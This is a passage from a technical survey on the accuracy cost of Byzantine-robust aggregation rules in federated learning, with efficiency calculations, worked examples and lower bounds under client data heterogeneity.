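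We would expect this if the loss comes from both extra variance and bias. A running average cancels much of the noise from small batches, but not the lasting differences between clients' data.

### How many attackers the server prepares for

The most direct way to measure how much accuracy is lost to caution is to keep $b$ at zero and change $f$. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) did this in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and also varied how much the clients' data differed. No run had attackers, so attacks can't explain any change in accuracy. The results supported their theory, in which the worst-case aggregation error without attackers grows with $f$.

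The researchers' own department at Nanjing University summarizes the paper in *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) and adds that switching to the plain mean near the end of training can improve accuracy if all clients are healthy. This fits the earlier example in which the mean and the median made nearly the same progress until the model approached its optimum.

A small example shows how a larger $f$ can hurt when clients differ. Suppose 20 honest clients take part and only three of them have photos of ships. The model already fits the other 17 clients' data, so in some entry of the update those clients send 0, while the three send 1. The trimmed mean then gives:

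| $f$ | Values kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 zeros and 3 ones | 0.15 |
| 1 | 16 zeros and 2 ones | 0.11 |
| 2 | 15 zeros and 1 one | 0.06 |
| 3 | 14 zeros | 0 |

Once $f$ reaches the number of clients with ships, the trimmed mean leaves out ships entirely, and more rounds don't help. If every client had some photos of ships, the 20 values would lie close together and trimming would change little. This is why a high $f$ and differences between clients' data are worse together than either is alone.

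How much a rule discards at a given $f$ also depends on the rule. With 20 clients and $f = 5$, the trimmed mean keeps ten values for each entry, Multi-Krum can keep 13 clients, and Krum keeps one. Setting $f = 0$ removes the trimmed mean's loss but not Krum's. The bucketing experiment had no Byzantine clients and no separate setting for Krum, so Krum apparently ran with $f = 0$, and it still lost 9 points on the sorted digits.

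Rules compared in the same table can therefore offer quite different protection. Kritharakis and colleagues set the trimmed mean to drop the two highest and two lowest of ten values, which protects against two Byzantine clients. They set $f = 5$ for Krum, which is half of the clients and more than any aggregator can guarantee to withstand. The trimmed mean nearly tied without an attack, but when five clients attacked by reversing the signs of their updates, its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Krum's accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

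Researchers who run a benchmark know how many attackers they will include and can set $f$ to match. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, point out that in practice the server usually has to estimate this number. An operator who guesses high to be safe may lose more accuracy than researchers measure in a benchmark with a modest $f$.

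### When low accuracy looks like stability

Many papers judge a defence by how far accuracy falls when an attack begins, which can make a poor aggregator look good. The quantum study by Mathur and colleagues is a clear example. It tested Krum, Multi-Krum and three defences that look for suspicious behaviour. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, Mud-HoG examines the history of each client's gradients, and FLGuardian screens updates for signs of poisoning. The figures are for MNIST, and the attacked column averages over all attacks and all numbers of attackers.

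| Aggregator | No attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud-HoG | 91.79 | 69.05 | 22.74 |
| FoolsGold | 89.15 | 67.01 | 22.14 |
| Multi-Krum | 85.00 | 69.83 | 15.17 |
| FLGuardian | 76.53 | 55.22 | 21.31 |
| Krum | 48.13 | 46.81 | 1.32 |

Krum loses by far the least accuracy when attacked, but its accuracy under attack is also the lowest. Mathur and colleagues warn that some defences seem stable only because their accuracy is already low without an attack. Across the paper's attacked runs on MNIST, the plain mean averaged about 68% accuracy, about 21 points above Krum.

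A small drop in accuracy under attack can also reflect real protection. In the CIFAR-10 test by Kritharakis and colleagues, Krum scored 60.3% without an attack and between 59.0% and 60.2% under three different attacks, while the mean fell to 32% or lower. Krum was seven points less accurate than the mean without an attack, but at least 28 points more accurate under attack. To tell whether a small drop reflects protection, a reader needs the accuracy of the plain mean both with and without the attack.

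### Seeds, tuning and the length of training

The result of a training run depends on the model's random starting weights, the order of the examples and often the random division of data among clients, which can matter a great deal when clients differ. Under one of the quantum study's attacks, the plain mean scored 41% on MNIST with one malicious client out of 20 but 75% with two. Mathur and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to the random mix of digits that each client receives. If chance can outweigh the effect of a second attacker, it can also create or hide a gap of several points between aggregators. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, Mud-HoG scored 71.23% and the plain mean 70.15%. Both figures are averages over five seeds, reported without a spread, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is real.

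One remedy is to run every aggregator with the same clients, data and seeds, so that an unlucky division of the data affects them all. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts a training method called Muon to Byzantine clients, includes such a comparison on CIFAR-10. All runs use the same 20 honest clients and the same five seeds. The server also receives five further messages, which are forged in the attacked runs and are copies of the honest clients' mean in the runs without an attack.

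This isolates the effect of an attack well, because the honest data never change. But it probably understates the loss without an attack, since the copies pull a robust aggregator towards the mean. In the earlier example with clients at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the mean is 4. If a sixth client sends 4, the median rises to 3.5, and if a seventh does the same, it reaches 4 and equals the mean. Real extra clients would send their own updates, which may be far from the mean.

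The comparison uses macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which avoids the problem with the unbalanced digits. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would have a macro-accuracy of 30%, however rare the other digits were in the test set.

Learning rates are another source of unfairness, because these studies each used the same settings for all aggregators. Karimireddy and colleagues used a default rate of 0.01, Kritharakis and colleagues used the default settings of Adam (a method that adapts the step size for each weight), and Mathur and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 with a variant of Adam. Krum's output is noisier than the mean, so Krum might do better with smaller steps, and tuning the rate could recover part of its lost accuracy. Tuning would help less where the loss comes from bias.

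*Byzantine-Robust Muon* picks the rate with the best average no-attack accuracy across two aggregators, using runs separate from those that provide the final results. This favours neither aggregator by design, but the shared rate may not be the best for either.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how long training runs. According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), Krum can need up to $n$ times as many steps as averaging when there are no attackers. An experiment that stops early may therefore show a loss that longer training could recover.

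Papers also differ in which accuracy they report. The bucketing paper averages accuracy over the last 150 of 4,500 training steps, after most of the learning has happened. Kritharakis and colleagues average from round 15, when their attacks begin, to round 50. If they used the same window for the runs without an attack, their figures include a good deal of early training, and part of Krum's seven-point loss on CIFAR-10 may be due to slow learning. The ByzFL library takes the best accuracy at any point in a run, which penalizes a rule less for learning slowly or becoming unstable later.

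The size of the test set also limits precision. Kritharakis and colleagues measured accuracy on as many images as one client held, 5,000 for CIFAR-10. A score of 67% on 5,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, roughly the size of the gaps between the mean and the better robust rules. Because every rule was tested on the same images, the differences between rules are more reliable than the individual scores, but a gap of half a point is still weak evidence of a difference on new images.

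Almost all of these figures come from small image classifiers, and they may not carry over to language models. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* includes language experiments, but two of the nine clients in them are Byzantine, so they don't measure the accuracy lost without an attack. Given the warning about language tasks in the paper that introduced centered clipping, near ties on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that a robust aggregator would lose as little accuracy on a phone keyboard's language model.

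## What does robustness cost when clients' data are alike?

Suppose all clients draw their examples from the same source. Their honest updates then differ only by random noise, and if the noise is symmetric, the median and the trimmed mean have no bias and lose accuracy only through extra variance. Statisticians describe this loss as a lack of efficiency. For Gaussian noise no unbiased rule fluctuates less than the mean, so the efficiency of an aggregator is

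$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{variance of the mean}}{\text{variance of the aggregator's output}}$$

An aggregator with an efficiency of 64% needs 100 clients to be as precise as the mean of 64.

### Efficiency under Gaussian noise

Take a single entry of the updates, and let each client's value be the true gradient plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $n$ clients has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With many clients, the variance of the median is

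$$\frac{1}{4n\,\phi(0)^2}$$

where $\phi(0)$ is the height of the noise density at its centre. The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so it is precise when values crowd near the middle. For Gaussian noise $\phi(0) = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, and the variance comes to $\frac{\pi}{2}\sigma^2/n$, which is 57% more than the mean's. The efficiency is $2/\pi$, or 64%, so 20 clients count as about 13. (With very few clients the median does slightly better than this. With five, its efficiency is about 70%.)

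*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers how to combine reports from several monitors when some may be Byzantine. It confirms the factor of $\pi/2$ by simulation and concludes that "There is no free robustness". That is right for the median, but other robust rules lose much less accuracy.

For the trimmed mean, let $\beta = f/n$ be the share of values that the server cuts at each end, and let $q$ be the cutoff, the level that a share $\beta$ of the noise exceeds. With many clients, the error of the trimmed mean is close to the average of

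$$\frac{\psi(x_i)}{1-2\beta}$$

where $x_i$ is client $i$'s noise and $\psi$ leaves it unchanged between $-q$ and $q$ but replaces anything outside by the nearer cutoff. The variance of the trimmed mean is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n(1-2\beta)^2}\left[\int_{-q}^{q} x^2 \phi(x)\,dx + 2\beta q^2\right]$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the cutoff is 1.28, the integral is 0.350 and the second term is 0.328. Their sum divided by $0.8^2$ is 1.06, so the efficiency is 94%. The server drops a fifth of the values but loses only 6% of the precision, because a dropped value still affects which others are kept. In the formula, each dropped value counts as if it lay at the cutoff.

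Krum returns one client's update. In a model with many weights and independent noise in each, all updates lie about equally far from the true gradient, so picking the most central one gains little. Its variance is about $\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for the mean of $n$ updates.

| Aggregator, with 20 clients | Efficiency | Clients it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 20 |
| Trimmed mean, $f = 1$ | 97% | 19.5 |
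| Trimmed mean, $f = 2$ | 94% | 19 |
| Trimmed mean, $f = 5$ | 84% | 17 |
| Median | 64% | 13 |
| Krum | about 5% | 1 |

The geometric median becomes more efficient as the number of model weights grows. With one weight, it is the ordinary median. If the noise is equally strong in every entry, its efficiency rises to 79% with two weights and 95% with ten, and approaches 100% with thousands. The geometric median in effect divides each client's deviation by its length, and in high dimensions these lengths are nearly equal, so every client counts about equally. Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures, but they still fit the bucketing experiment on MNIST, where with similar data the geometric median came much closer to the mean than the coordinate-wise median did.

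A less efficient aggregator doesn't have to produce a worse model, because training averages over many rounds. Suppose the objective is $F(x) = x^2/2$ and the server receives the gradient $x$ plus fresh noise with variance $v$ in each round. With a small step size $\eta$, the model eventually fluctuates around the optimum, with an average excess loss of about $\eta v/4$. Switching from the mean to the median raises $v$ by 57%, which raises the excess loss by the same proportion. The operator can offset this by cutting the step size by a little over a third, but training then takes about 57% more rounds.

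### When each client has a fixed set of examples

More rounds help only if the noise changes from round to round. If a client uses all $N$ of its examples in every round, the peculiarities of that sample affect every update in the same way, and the resulting error never averages out.

Yin and colleagues analysed this case. They measured how far the trained weights end up from the best weights for the whole population that the examples come from. Let $\alpha = b/n$ now stand for the share of clients that are Byzantine. For strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the errors are at most of order

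$$\text{trimmed mean:}\quad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

$$\text{median:}\quad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

A single client's sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The first term is the part of this error that attackers can exploit, and the second is what remains after averaging over $n$ clients. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better order than the sum of these two terms, however much the clients communicate. Earlier proofs for the median guaranteed only an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ even with no attackers, which is the same order as a single client's error.

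At $\alpha = 0$ the trimmed mean's error falls to $1/\sqrt{nN}$, the order that the plain mean achieves with all the data. But this holds only if the server knows that nobody will attack. The theorem contains the trimmed share $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, and the rate above assumes that the server sets $\beta$ to a fixed multiple of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ that means trimming nothing, and then the trimmed mean is the plain mean. A cautious server that cuts a tenth at each end has the bound

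$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

With 1,000 clients the first term is about three times the second, and adding clients does not reduce it.

This bound overstates the accuracy usually lost by trimming too much. Under Gaussian noise, trimming a tenth of the values at each end raises the variance by 6% and causes no bias. The bound is looser because it also covers skewed noise, where trimming can cause a lasting error, as in the earlier example with a thin tail on one side. If every client computes its gradient from many examples, the skew largely averages out before the server trims.

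The median needs no estimate of $\alpha$, but its bound has the extra term $1/N$. This is the bias from skewness again, in a milder form. When a client averages $N$ gradients, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ and the skewness does too, so the distance between the median and the mean is roughly

$$\frac{s\,\sigma}{6N}$$

where $\sigma$ and $s$ are the standard deviation and skewness of a single example's gradient. More clients don't reduce this distance, so it matters most when there are many clients with little data each. With 10,000 phones holding 100 examples each, $1/\sqrt{nN}$ is 0.001 and $1/N$ is 0.01. With 100 hospitals holding 10,000 examples each, $1/N$ is ten times smaller than $1/\sqrt{nN}$. For symmetric noise the bias is zero, although the theorem still includes the term, because Yin and colleagues use a measure of skewness that is positive even for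 symmetric distributions.

In their experiment on MNIST, 40 clients with randomly divided data trained a simple linear classifier. The plain mean reached 88.0% without an attack. When 5% of the clients computed their gradients from false labels, the plain mean fell to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Because these runs include attackers, they don't isolate the accuracy lost by using a robust rule, but both robust rules came within about a point of the plain mean without an attack.

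The two rules remain common choices in distributed statistics. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), for example, offers both as options in one algorithm.

### Robust estimators that waste little

Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning* that researchers generally accepted the median's lower efficiency as necessary for robustness. Statisticians had been designing robust rules that avoid most of this efficiency loss since the 1960s.

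Peter Huber's estimator, from 1964, combines the mean with the median. It returns the value $z$ that minimises $\sum_i \rho(u_i - z)$, where

$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le k \\ k|r| - k^2/2 & \text{if } |r| > k \end{cases}$$

Nearby values count as in the mean and distant ones as in the median. A very large $k$ gives the mean, and as $k$ approaches zero the result approaches the median. With $k = 1.345\sigma$ the efficiency under Gaussian noise is 95%. (Centered clipping, if the server repeats it until the output stops changing, applies the same rule to whole vectors.)

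Without an attack, a trimmed mean that cuts about 9% of the values at each end is as efficient as Huber's estimator, but it fails once more than 9% of the clients attack. The error of Huber's estimator stays bounded as long as attackers are a minority, because the rule limits each client's influence instead of removing a set number of values.

Huber's estimator raises efficiency from the median's 64% to 95%, but it is less accurate under attack. If a small share $\alpha$ of clients all send extreme values on one side, they shift the median by about $1.25\,\alpha\sigma$ and Huber's estimator by about $1.64\,\alpha\sigma$.

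The server must also know $\sigma$ to set $k$, and it may receive forged information about $\sigma$ too. To guard against this, *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (2025) takes the geometric median of the clients' variance estimates, then combines their results with a Huber-type rule.

*High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (Yohai, 1987) introduced MM-estimators, which work in three stages. The first finds a rough estimate that withstands many bad values, even if it is inefficient. The second measures how widely the data scatter around this estimate. The third keeps the first stage's protection and improves efficiency by refining the estimate with a weighting that treats nearby values almost equally and reduces the weight of distant ones, eventually to zero.

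Vlaski and colleagues used this method as an aggregator, starting from the median of each entry. They tested it with 32 clients on a linear regression with ten weights and Gaussian noise, and it performed about as well as averaging when nobody attacked. Their convergence theorem is less informative about efficiency because it assumes that the rule gives honest clients nearly full weight and attackers nearly none.

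That assumption is reasonable when honest updates are alike. But for the five updates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the same procedure with its usual settings returns about 2.5, because it gives the 10 no weight. If the fifth client is honest, this is 1.5 below the true mean of 4, a larger error than the median's 1. High efficiency under Gaussian noise therefore does not prevent bias when clients differ.

*Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) tuned its adjustable aggregators for an efficiency of 95%. Without outliers, training was fastest with the mean and slowest with the median, as expected from their efficiencies. But an aggregator could fail with a moderate share of attackers if they tailored their updates to it.

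Even the last 5% is avoidable in principle. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, described an estimator that is fully efficient for large samples if the assumed noise model is correct, and is still robust to small departures from it. In our setting, the server would first estimate the density $\hat g$ of the clients' values and then choose the Gaussian density $f_\theta$ that minimises

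$$\int \left(\sqrt{f_\theta(x)} - \sqrt{\hat g(x)}\right)^2 dx$$

This is the same as maximising the overlap $\int \sqrt{f_\theta(x)\,\hat g(x)}\,dx$. If attackers send values far from everyone else's, those values lie where $f_\theta$ is almost zero, so they add almost nothing to the overlap. When nobody attacks, $\hat g$ approaches the true density as more clients join, and the estimate becomes as precise as the mean. Beran's companion paper, *Robust Location Estimates*, reports that efficiency at a given density and robustness near it "prove compatible".

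This seems paradoxical, because a fully efficient rule must respond to a tiny amount of contamination almost exactly as the mean does. In *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, Lindsay showed that the influence curve, the standard measure of this response, is a poor guide to the robustness of Beran's estimator. Lindsay also gave a result under which such methods withstand up to 50% contamination. But full efficiency is a large-sample property, and 20 clients give only a rough estimate of a density.

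*Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical rule. The server starts from the median and places $K$ levels around it, spaced so that Gaussian noise would divide the clients into $K+1$ equal groups. It then counts how many clients fall below each level and corrects the median if the counts are lopsided. Each client can change the correction only by a limited amount, so the rule still tolerates nearly half the clients being Byzantine. Its efficiency exceeds 90% with five levels and approaches $3/\pi$, or 95.5%, as $K$ grows.

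Tu and colleagues tested the rule on estimating a mean with 30 entries from 101 machines, each with 1,000 Gaussian examples. Without attackers, the average error was 0.0211 for the median and 0.0175 for the corrected version. The plain mean's expected error in this setup is 0.0171, so the correction removed about nine tenths of the gap between the median and the mean. The corrected version's error was 17% lower than the median's without attackers, and 9% lower when 15% of the machines sent random values. Many federated systems don't meet the method's two requirements. The server needs trustworthy data of its own to estimate the spread, and the efficiency result assumes that each client has many examples relative to the number of clients.

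### Larger batches and momentum

Instead of changing the aggregator, an operator can reduce the noise in the updates. If clients send gradients computed from $B$ examples each, the expected squared distance between two honest updates is

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|u_i - u_j\right\|^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{B} + \left\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_j(w)\right\|^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the total variance of one example's gradient over all entries. When clients have like data, the second term is zero. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) treats robust aggregators as a class whose distance from the honest mean has a limit set by the variance of the honest updates. Larger batches lower this limit. They leave the median's efficiency at 64%, but both variances shrink, so the difference between them shrinks too.

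Momentum has a similar effect without computing more gradients per round. Each client sends

$$m_t = (1-\gamma)\,g_t + \gamma\, m_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is its latest gradient and $\gamma$ is below 1. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as averaging over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ past gradients, which is ten for $\gamma = 0.9$. If the model changes slowly, the variance of what the client sends falls by a factor of 19.

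Momentum doesn't reduce the noise that the plain mean accumulates over training, because it only spreads each round's noise over later rounds. It does reduce the median's accumulated noise. With Gaussian noise and many clients, if each client's values in two rounds have correlation $r$, the medians of those rounds have a lower correlation, $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$. For $r = 0.9$ it is about 0.71. The median's errors therefore cancel faster over time than the mean's. Summing these correlations for $\gamma = 0.9$ puts the median's accumulated noise only about 10% above the mean's, compared with 57% without momentum.

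The results in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2024) fit this calculation. Yang, Shi and Li trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, divided randomly among eight clients, with momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate tuned separately for each setup. With batches of 32 and no attack, centered clipping reached 92.5%, the median 92.3%, the geometric median 92.0% and Krum 91.1%. They give no figure for the plain mean, but the median was within 0.2 points of centered clipping, the best robust rule. Krum trailed by only 1.4 points although it used one client in eight, which suggests that poor tuning may explain part of its larger losses elsewhere.

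Larger batches did not improve accuracy without an attack. Yang and colleagues held the total number of gradient computations fixed, so a batch 16 times as large meant a sixteenth as many steps. Going from 32 to 512 examples per client lowered the median's no-attack accuracy from 92.3% to 87.3%. When three of the eight clients attacked by hiding small distortions in the noise, the same change raised the median's accuracy from 33.1% to 83.3%. An operator who chooses large batches as a precaution can therefore lose five points when nobody attacks, even though the aggregator has become more precise. Rescaling every server step to a standard length recovered some of this loss, raising the median's no-attack accuracy with the larger batch to 89.1%.

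When clients' data are alike, the accuracy lost to robustness varies, depending largely on the operator's choice of aggregator and training settings. When their data differ, neither larger batches nor momentum removes the second term in the formula for the distance between honest updates.

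## Must a robust aggregator lose accuracy when clients' data differ?

A robust aggregator must lose accuracy in the worst case. If $f$ honest clients have unusual data, their updates can look exactly like an attack by $f$ Byzantine clients, so a server that withstands the attack will ignore these honest clients too. Researchers have proved how large the resulting error must be, both in a single round and in the final model. The proofs are for worst-case updates, so a real system may lose much less.

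### A guarantee for every possible set of honest clients

The proofs need an exact definition of robustness. The usual one comes from *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregator $A$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for all updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\left\| A(u_1, \dots, u_n) - \bar u_S \right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \left\| u_i - \bar u_S \right\|^2$$

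where $\bar u_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. If the clients in $S$ are the honest ones, the left side is the squared aggregation error, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The number $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

The plain mean fails this test for any $f$ of 1 or more, because a single client can drag it arbitrarily far.

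If all the honest clients in $S$ send the same vector, their variance is zero, so the definition requires the aggregator to return that vector exactly, whatever the other $f$ clients send.

### Eight clients send 0 and two send 10

Suppose eight clients send 0, two send 10, and the server has set $f = 2$. Let $S$ be the eight clients that sent 0. Their values have zero variance, so the aggregator has to return 0. The other two clients may be Byzantine, in which case 0 is the only correct answer.

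Now suppose that all ten are honest. The true mean is 2, so the squared error is 4. The variance of the ten updates is

$$\frac{8 \cdot (0-2)^2 + 2 \cdot (10-2)^2}{10} = 16$$

The squared error is therefore a quarter of the variance. Moving the two clients farther out doesn't change this ratio, because the error and the standard deviation grow in proportion.

The same steps work for any $n$ and $f$. Let $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send $D$. The aggregator must return 0, the mean is $fD/n$, and

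$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{variance}} = \frac{f^2D^2/n^2}{f(n-f)D^2/n^2} = \frac{f}{n-f}$$

For every $(f, \kappa)$-robust aggregator, there is some set of honest updates on which its squared error is at least $f/(n-f)$ times the variance of the updates. Yang and colleagues established this bound in their 2025 paper on no-attack accuracy. With ten clients ($n = 10$), the factor is 1/9 for $f = 1$ and 2/3 for $f = 4$, and it approaches 1 as $f$ approaches half of the clients.

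Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on estimating the number of Byzantine clients, extended the bound to cases where $b$ attackers are present and $b$ is at most $f$. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{f}{n-b-f}$$

(One remark in the paper misprints the value for $b = 0$, but its table has the correct $f/(n-f)$.) The attackers in this proof only need to send 0, as the majority does. If two of the eight clients that sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest updates are six zeros and two tens, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 18.75. The aggregator still returns 0, and the ratio rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so most of the unavoidable error in this example is present without an attack.

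### Rules that don't promise as much

A server could use an aggregator with a weaker guarantee, but it would then make an error under attack. Let $z$ be the output for the eight zeros and two tens. The error is $|z - 2|$ if the two outlying clients are honest and $|z|$ if they are Byzantine. Whatever $z$ is,

$$|z - 2| + |z| \ge 2$$

The plain mean returns 2, which is right if the two clients are honest and off by 2 if they aren't. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum return 0, which is off by 2 if the two clients are honest and right if they aren't. Centered clipping, with its centre at 0 and a radius of 2, returns 0.4, so its error is 1.6 in the honest case and 0.4 in the other. It doesn't satisfy the definition above because it doesn't return exactly 0, but its two errors still add up to 2, as they do for the other rules.

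This inequality doesn't require the majority to agree. Take any updates, pick out any $f$ clients, and let $D$ be the difference between their mean and the mean of the rest. The mean of all $n$ updates then lies $\frac{f}{n}\|D\|$ away from the mean of the rest, so for every aggregator

$$\text{error if the } f \text{ clients are honest} \;+\; \text{error if they are Byzantine} \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n}\left\| D \right\|$$

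If the server has only the updates, a better formula can't avoid this problem and can only change where the error occurs.

### How close the usual aggregators come to the bound

The trimmed mean attains the bound exactly. To see why, consider a single entry of the updates, with mean $m$, trimmed mean $t$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose $t$ is below $m$. The values that the rule keeps average to $t$, so their deviations from $t$ cancel, and the $f$ lowest values can only pull the mean down. The gap must therefore come from the $f$ highest values:

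$$n(m - t) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{top } f} (x_i - t)$$

Let $d$ be the amount by which those $f$ values exceed $m$ on average. The right side is then $f(d + m - t)$, and rearranging gives

$$m - t \le \frac{f}{n-f}\, d$$

A group of $f$ clients can't lie far above the mean without raising the variance, and the smallest variance compatible with $d$ is $\frac{f}{n-f}d^2$. Combining the two inequalities gives

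$$(m - t)^2 \le \frac{f}{n-f}\,\sigma^2$$

Adding up the entries gives the same ratio for whole vectors. No aggregator with a guarantee against $f$ Byzantine clients can have a better worst case when nobody attacks.

The formula also covers the median, which with 20 clients means dropping nine values at each end, so its ratio is 9/11. The geometric median's ratio is 1. For example, if ten clients send 0 and ten send 1, every point from 0 to 1 has the same total distance to the updates, so the rule may return 0 or 1, each one standard deviation from the mean.

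Chen and colleagues collected these no-attack values from Yang and colleagues' work, along with the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proved for when the full $f$ clients attack. They also derived a bound for Krum that covers both cases. With 20 clients and $f = 5$, the formulas give the following ratios of squared error to variance.

| Aggregator | No attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|
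| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | at most 4.5 |
| Median | 0.82 | at most 9 |
| Geometric median | 1 | at most 9 |
| Krum | at most 8 | at most 9 |
| Lower bound for any robust rule | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The entries marked "at most" are proven upper bounds that may be loose, so they don't show that Krum is eight times worse than the geometric median. The other figures are exact worst cases. A ratio of 0.33 means an error of up to 0.58 standard deviations, and the median's error can reach 0.90.

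The trimmed mean's ratio falls to zero as the server lowers $f$, while the ratios of the two medians, which have no parameter to adjust, stay the same.

### From one round to the final model

In the worst case the errors don't cancel out over the rounds, because the same honest clients are outliers every time.

Give the ten clients losses to match their updates. Eight have the loss $x^2/2$ and two have $(x-10)^2/2$. At any $x$, eight clients send the gradient $x$ and two send $x - 10$. Because the eight agree, the aggregator has to return $x$, and training ends at 0. The average loss is

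$$F(x) = \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + 8$$

so the best model is 2, and stopping at 0 costs an extra loss of 2. The squared gradient there is 4. The heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ is 16 in this example. The squared gradient is again a quarter of the variance.

In general, there are problems on which training with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust aggregator can't bring the average squared gradient below

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\zeta^2$$

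however long it runs. This floor rises with the number of attackers the server prepares for and with the differences between clients. If the clients' gradients move twice as far apart, it quadruples. Yang and colleagues proved lower bounds of this kind for gradient descent without attackers, both for general non-convex losses and for losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. This condition says that the loss can exceed its minimum by at most $1/(2\mu)$ times the squared gradient, for some constant $\mu$. The excess loss then has a floor of its own:

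$$\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{2\mu}$$

In the example $\mu$ is 1, and the formula gives the extra loss of 2.

Chen and colleagues proved the same lower bound on the error when clients take many local steps per round, and replaced $n-f$ by $n-b-f$ to allow for attackers. The extra steps don't lower the bound because the clients in the majority have identical losses, so they take identical steps and send identical updates. The Byzantine clients in this proof follow the protocol, so the error comes entirely from the server guarding against attacks that don't happen.

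A short calculation shows that the trimmed mean does no worse than the floor. Suppose clients send full gradients, the gradient of $F$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the server takes steps of size $1/L$. If $R_t$ is the aggregator's output in round $t$, a standard inequality for smooth functions gives

$$F(w_{t+1}) \le F(w_t) - \frac{1}{2L}\left\|\nabla F(w_t)\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{2L}\left\|R_t - \nabla F(w_t)\right\|^2$$

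The last term is the damage done by the aggregation error. Let $\kappa_0$ be the aggregator's worst-case ratio without attackers, the quantity in the table's first column of numbers. The squared error is then at most $\kappa_0\zeta^2$, and averaging over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\|\nabla F(w_t)\right\|^2 \le \frac{2L\,(F(w_0) - F^*)}{T} + \kappa_0\,\zeta^2$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The first term vanishes with time. For the trimmed mean, $\kappa_0$ is $f/(n-f)$, so what remains equals the floor. With 20 clients and $f = 5$, it is a third of $\zeta^2$. For the median the corresponding limit is 0.82 of $\zeta^2$.

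### The lower bound under attack

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had already proved a related result in their bucketing paper. It makes no assumption about the aggregator and applies to any training algorithm, including one that remembers every past update. If a share $\delta$ of the clients may be Byzantine, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that on some problem the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order

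$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Computing more gradients or training for longer doesn't lower it.

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same messages, so the algorithm ends at the same model in both. In the ten-client example, two clients behave as if their best model were 10 and eight as if theirs were 0. If all ten are honest, the right answer is 2. If the two are Byzantine clients pretending to have unusual data, the right answer is 0. The best compromise is 1, where the squared gradient is 1 in both situations.

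One of the two situations in this theorem has no attacker, although researchers usually cite the theorem as a limit on learning under attack. An algorithm must do badly in at least one of the two, but the theorem doesn't specify which. Yang and colleagues' bound does, because it assumes an $(f,\kappa)$-robust aggregator. Such an aggregator has to be exactly right when the eight agreeing clients are the only honest ones, so all the error occurs in the case without an attack, and the squared gradient there is 4 instead of 1.

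The floor of $\frac{f}{n-f}\zeta^2$ applies when the server must tolerate up to $f$ attackers, even if none attack. The bucketing paper's convergence theorem has no floor at $\delta = 0$ because it assumes that $\delta$ is given to the server. Its definition of a robust aggregator requires the exact mean in that case, and the theorem then gives the usual convergence rate of averaging. The paper's method averages the updates in random groups before applying a robust rule, and the groups get larger as $\delta$ falls. At $\delta = 0$ a single group contains every client, so the method is plain averaging.

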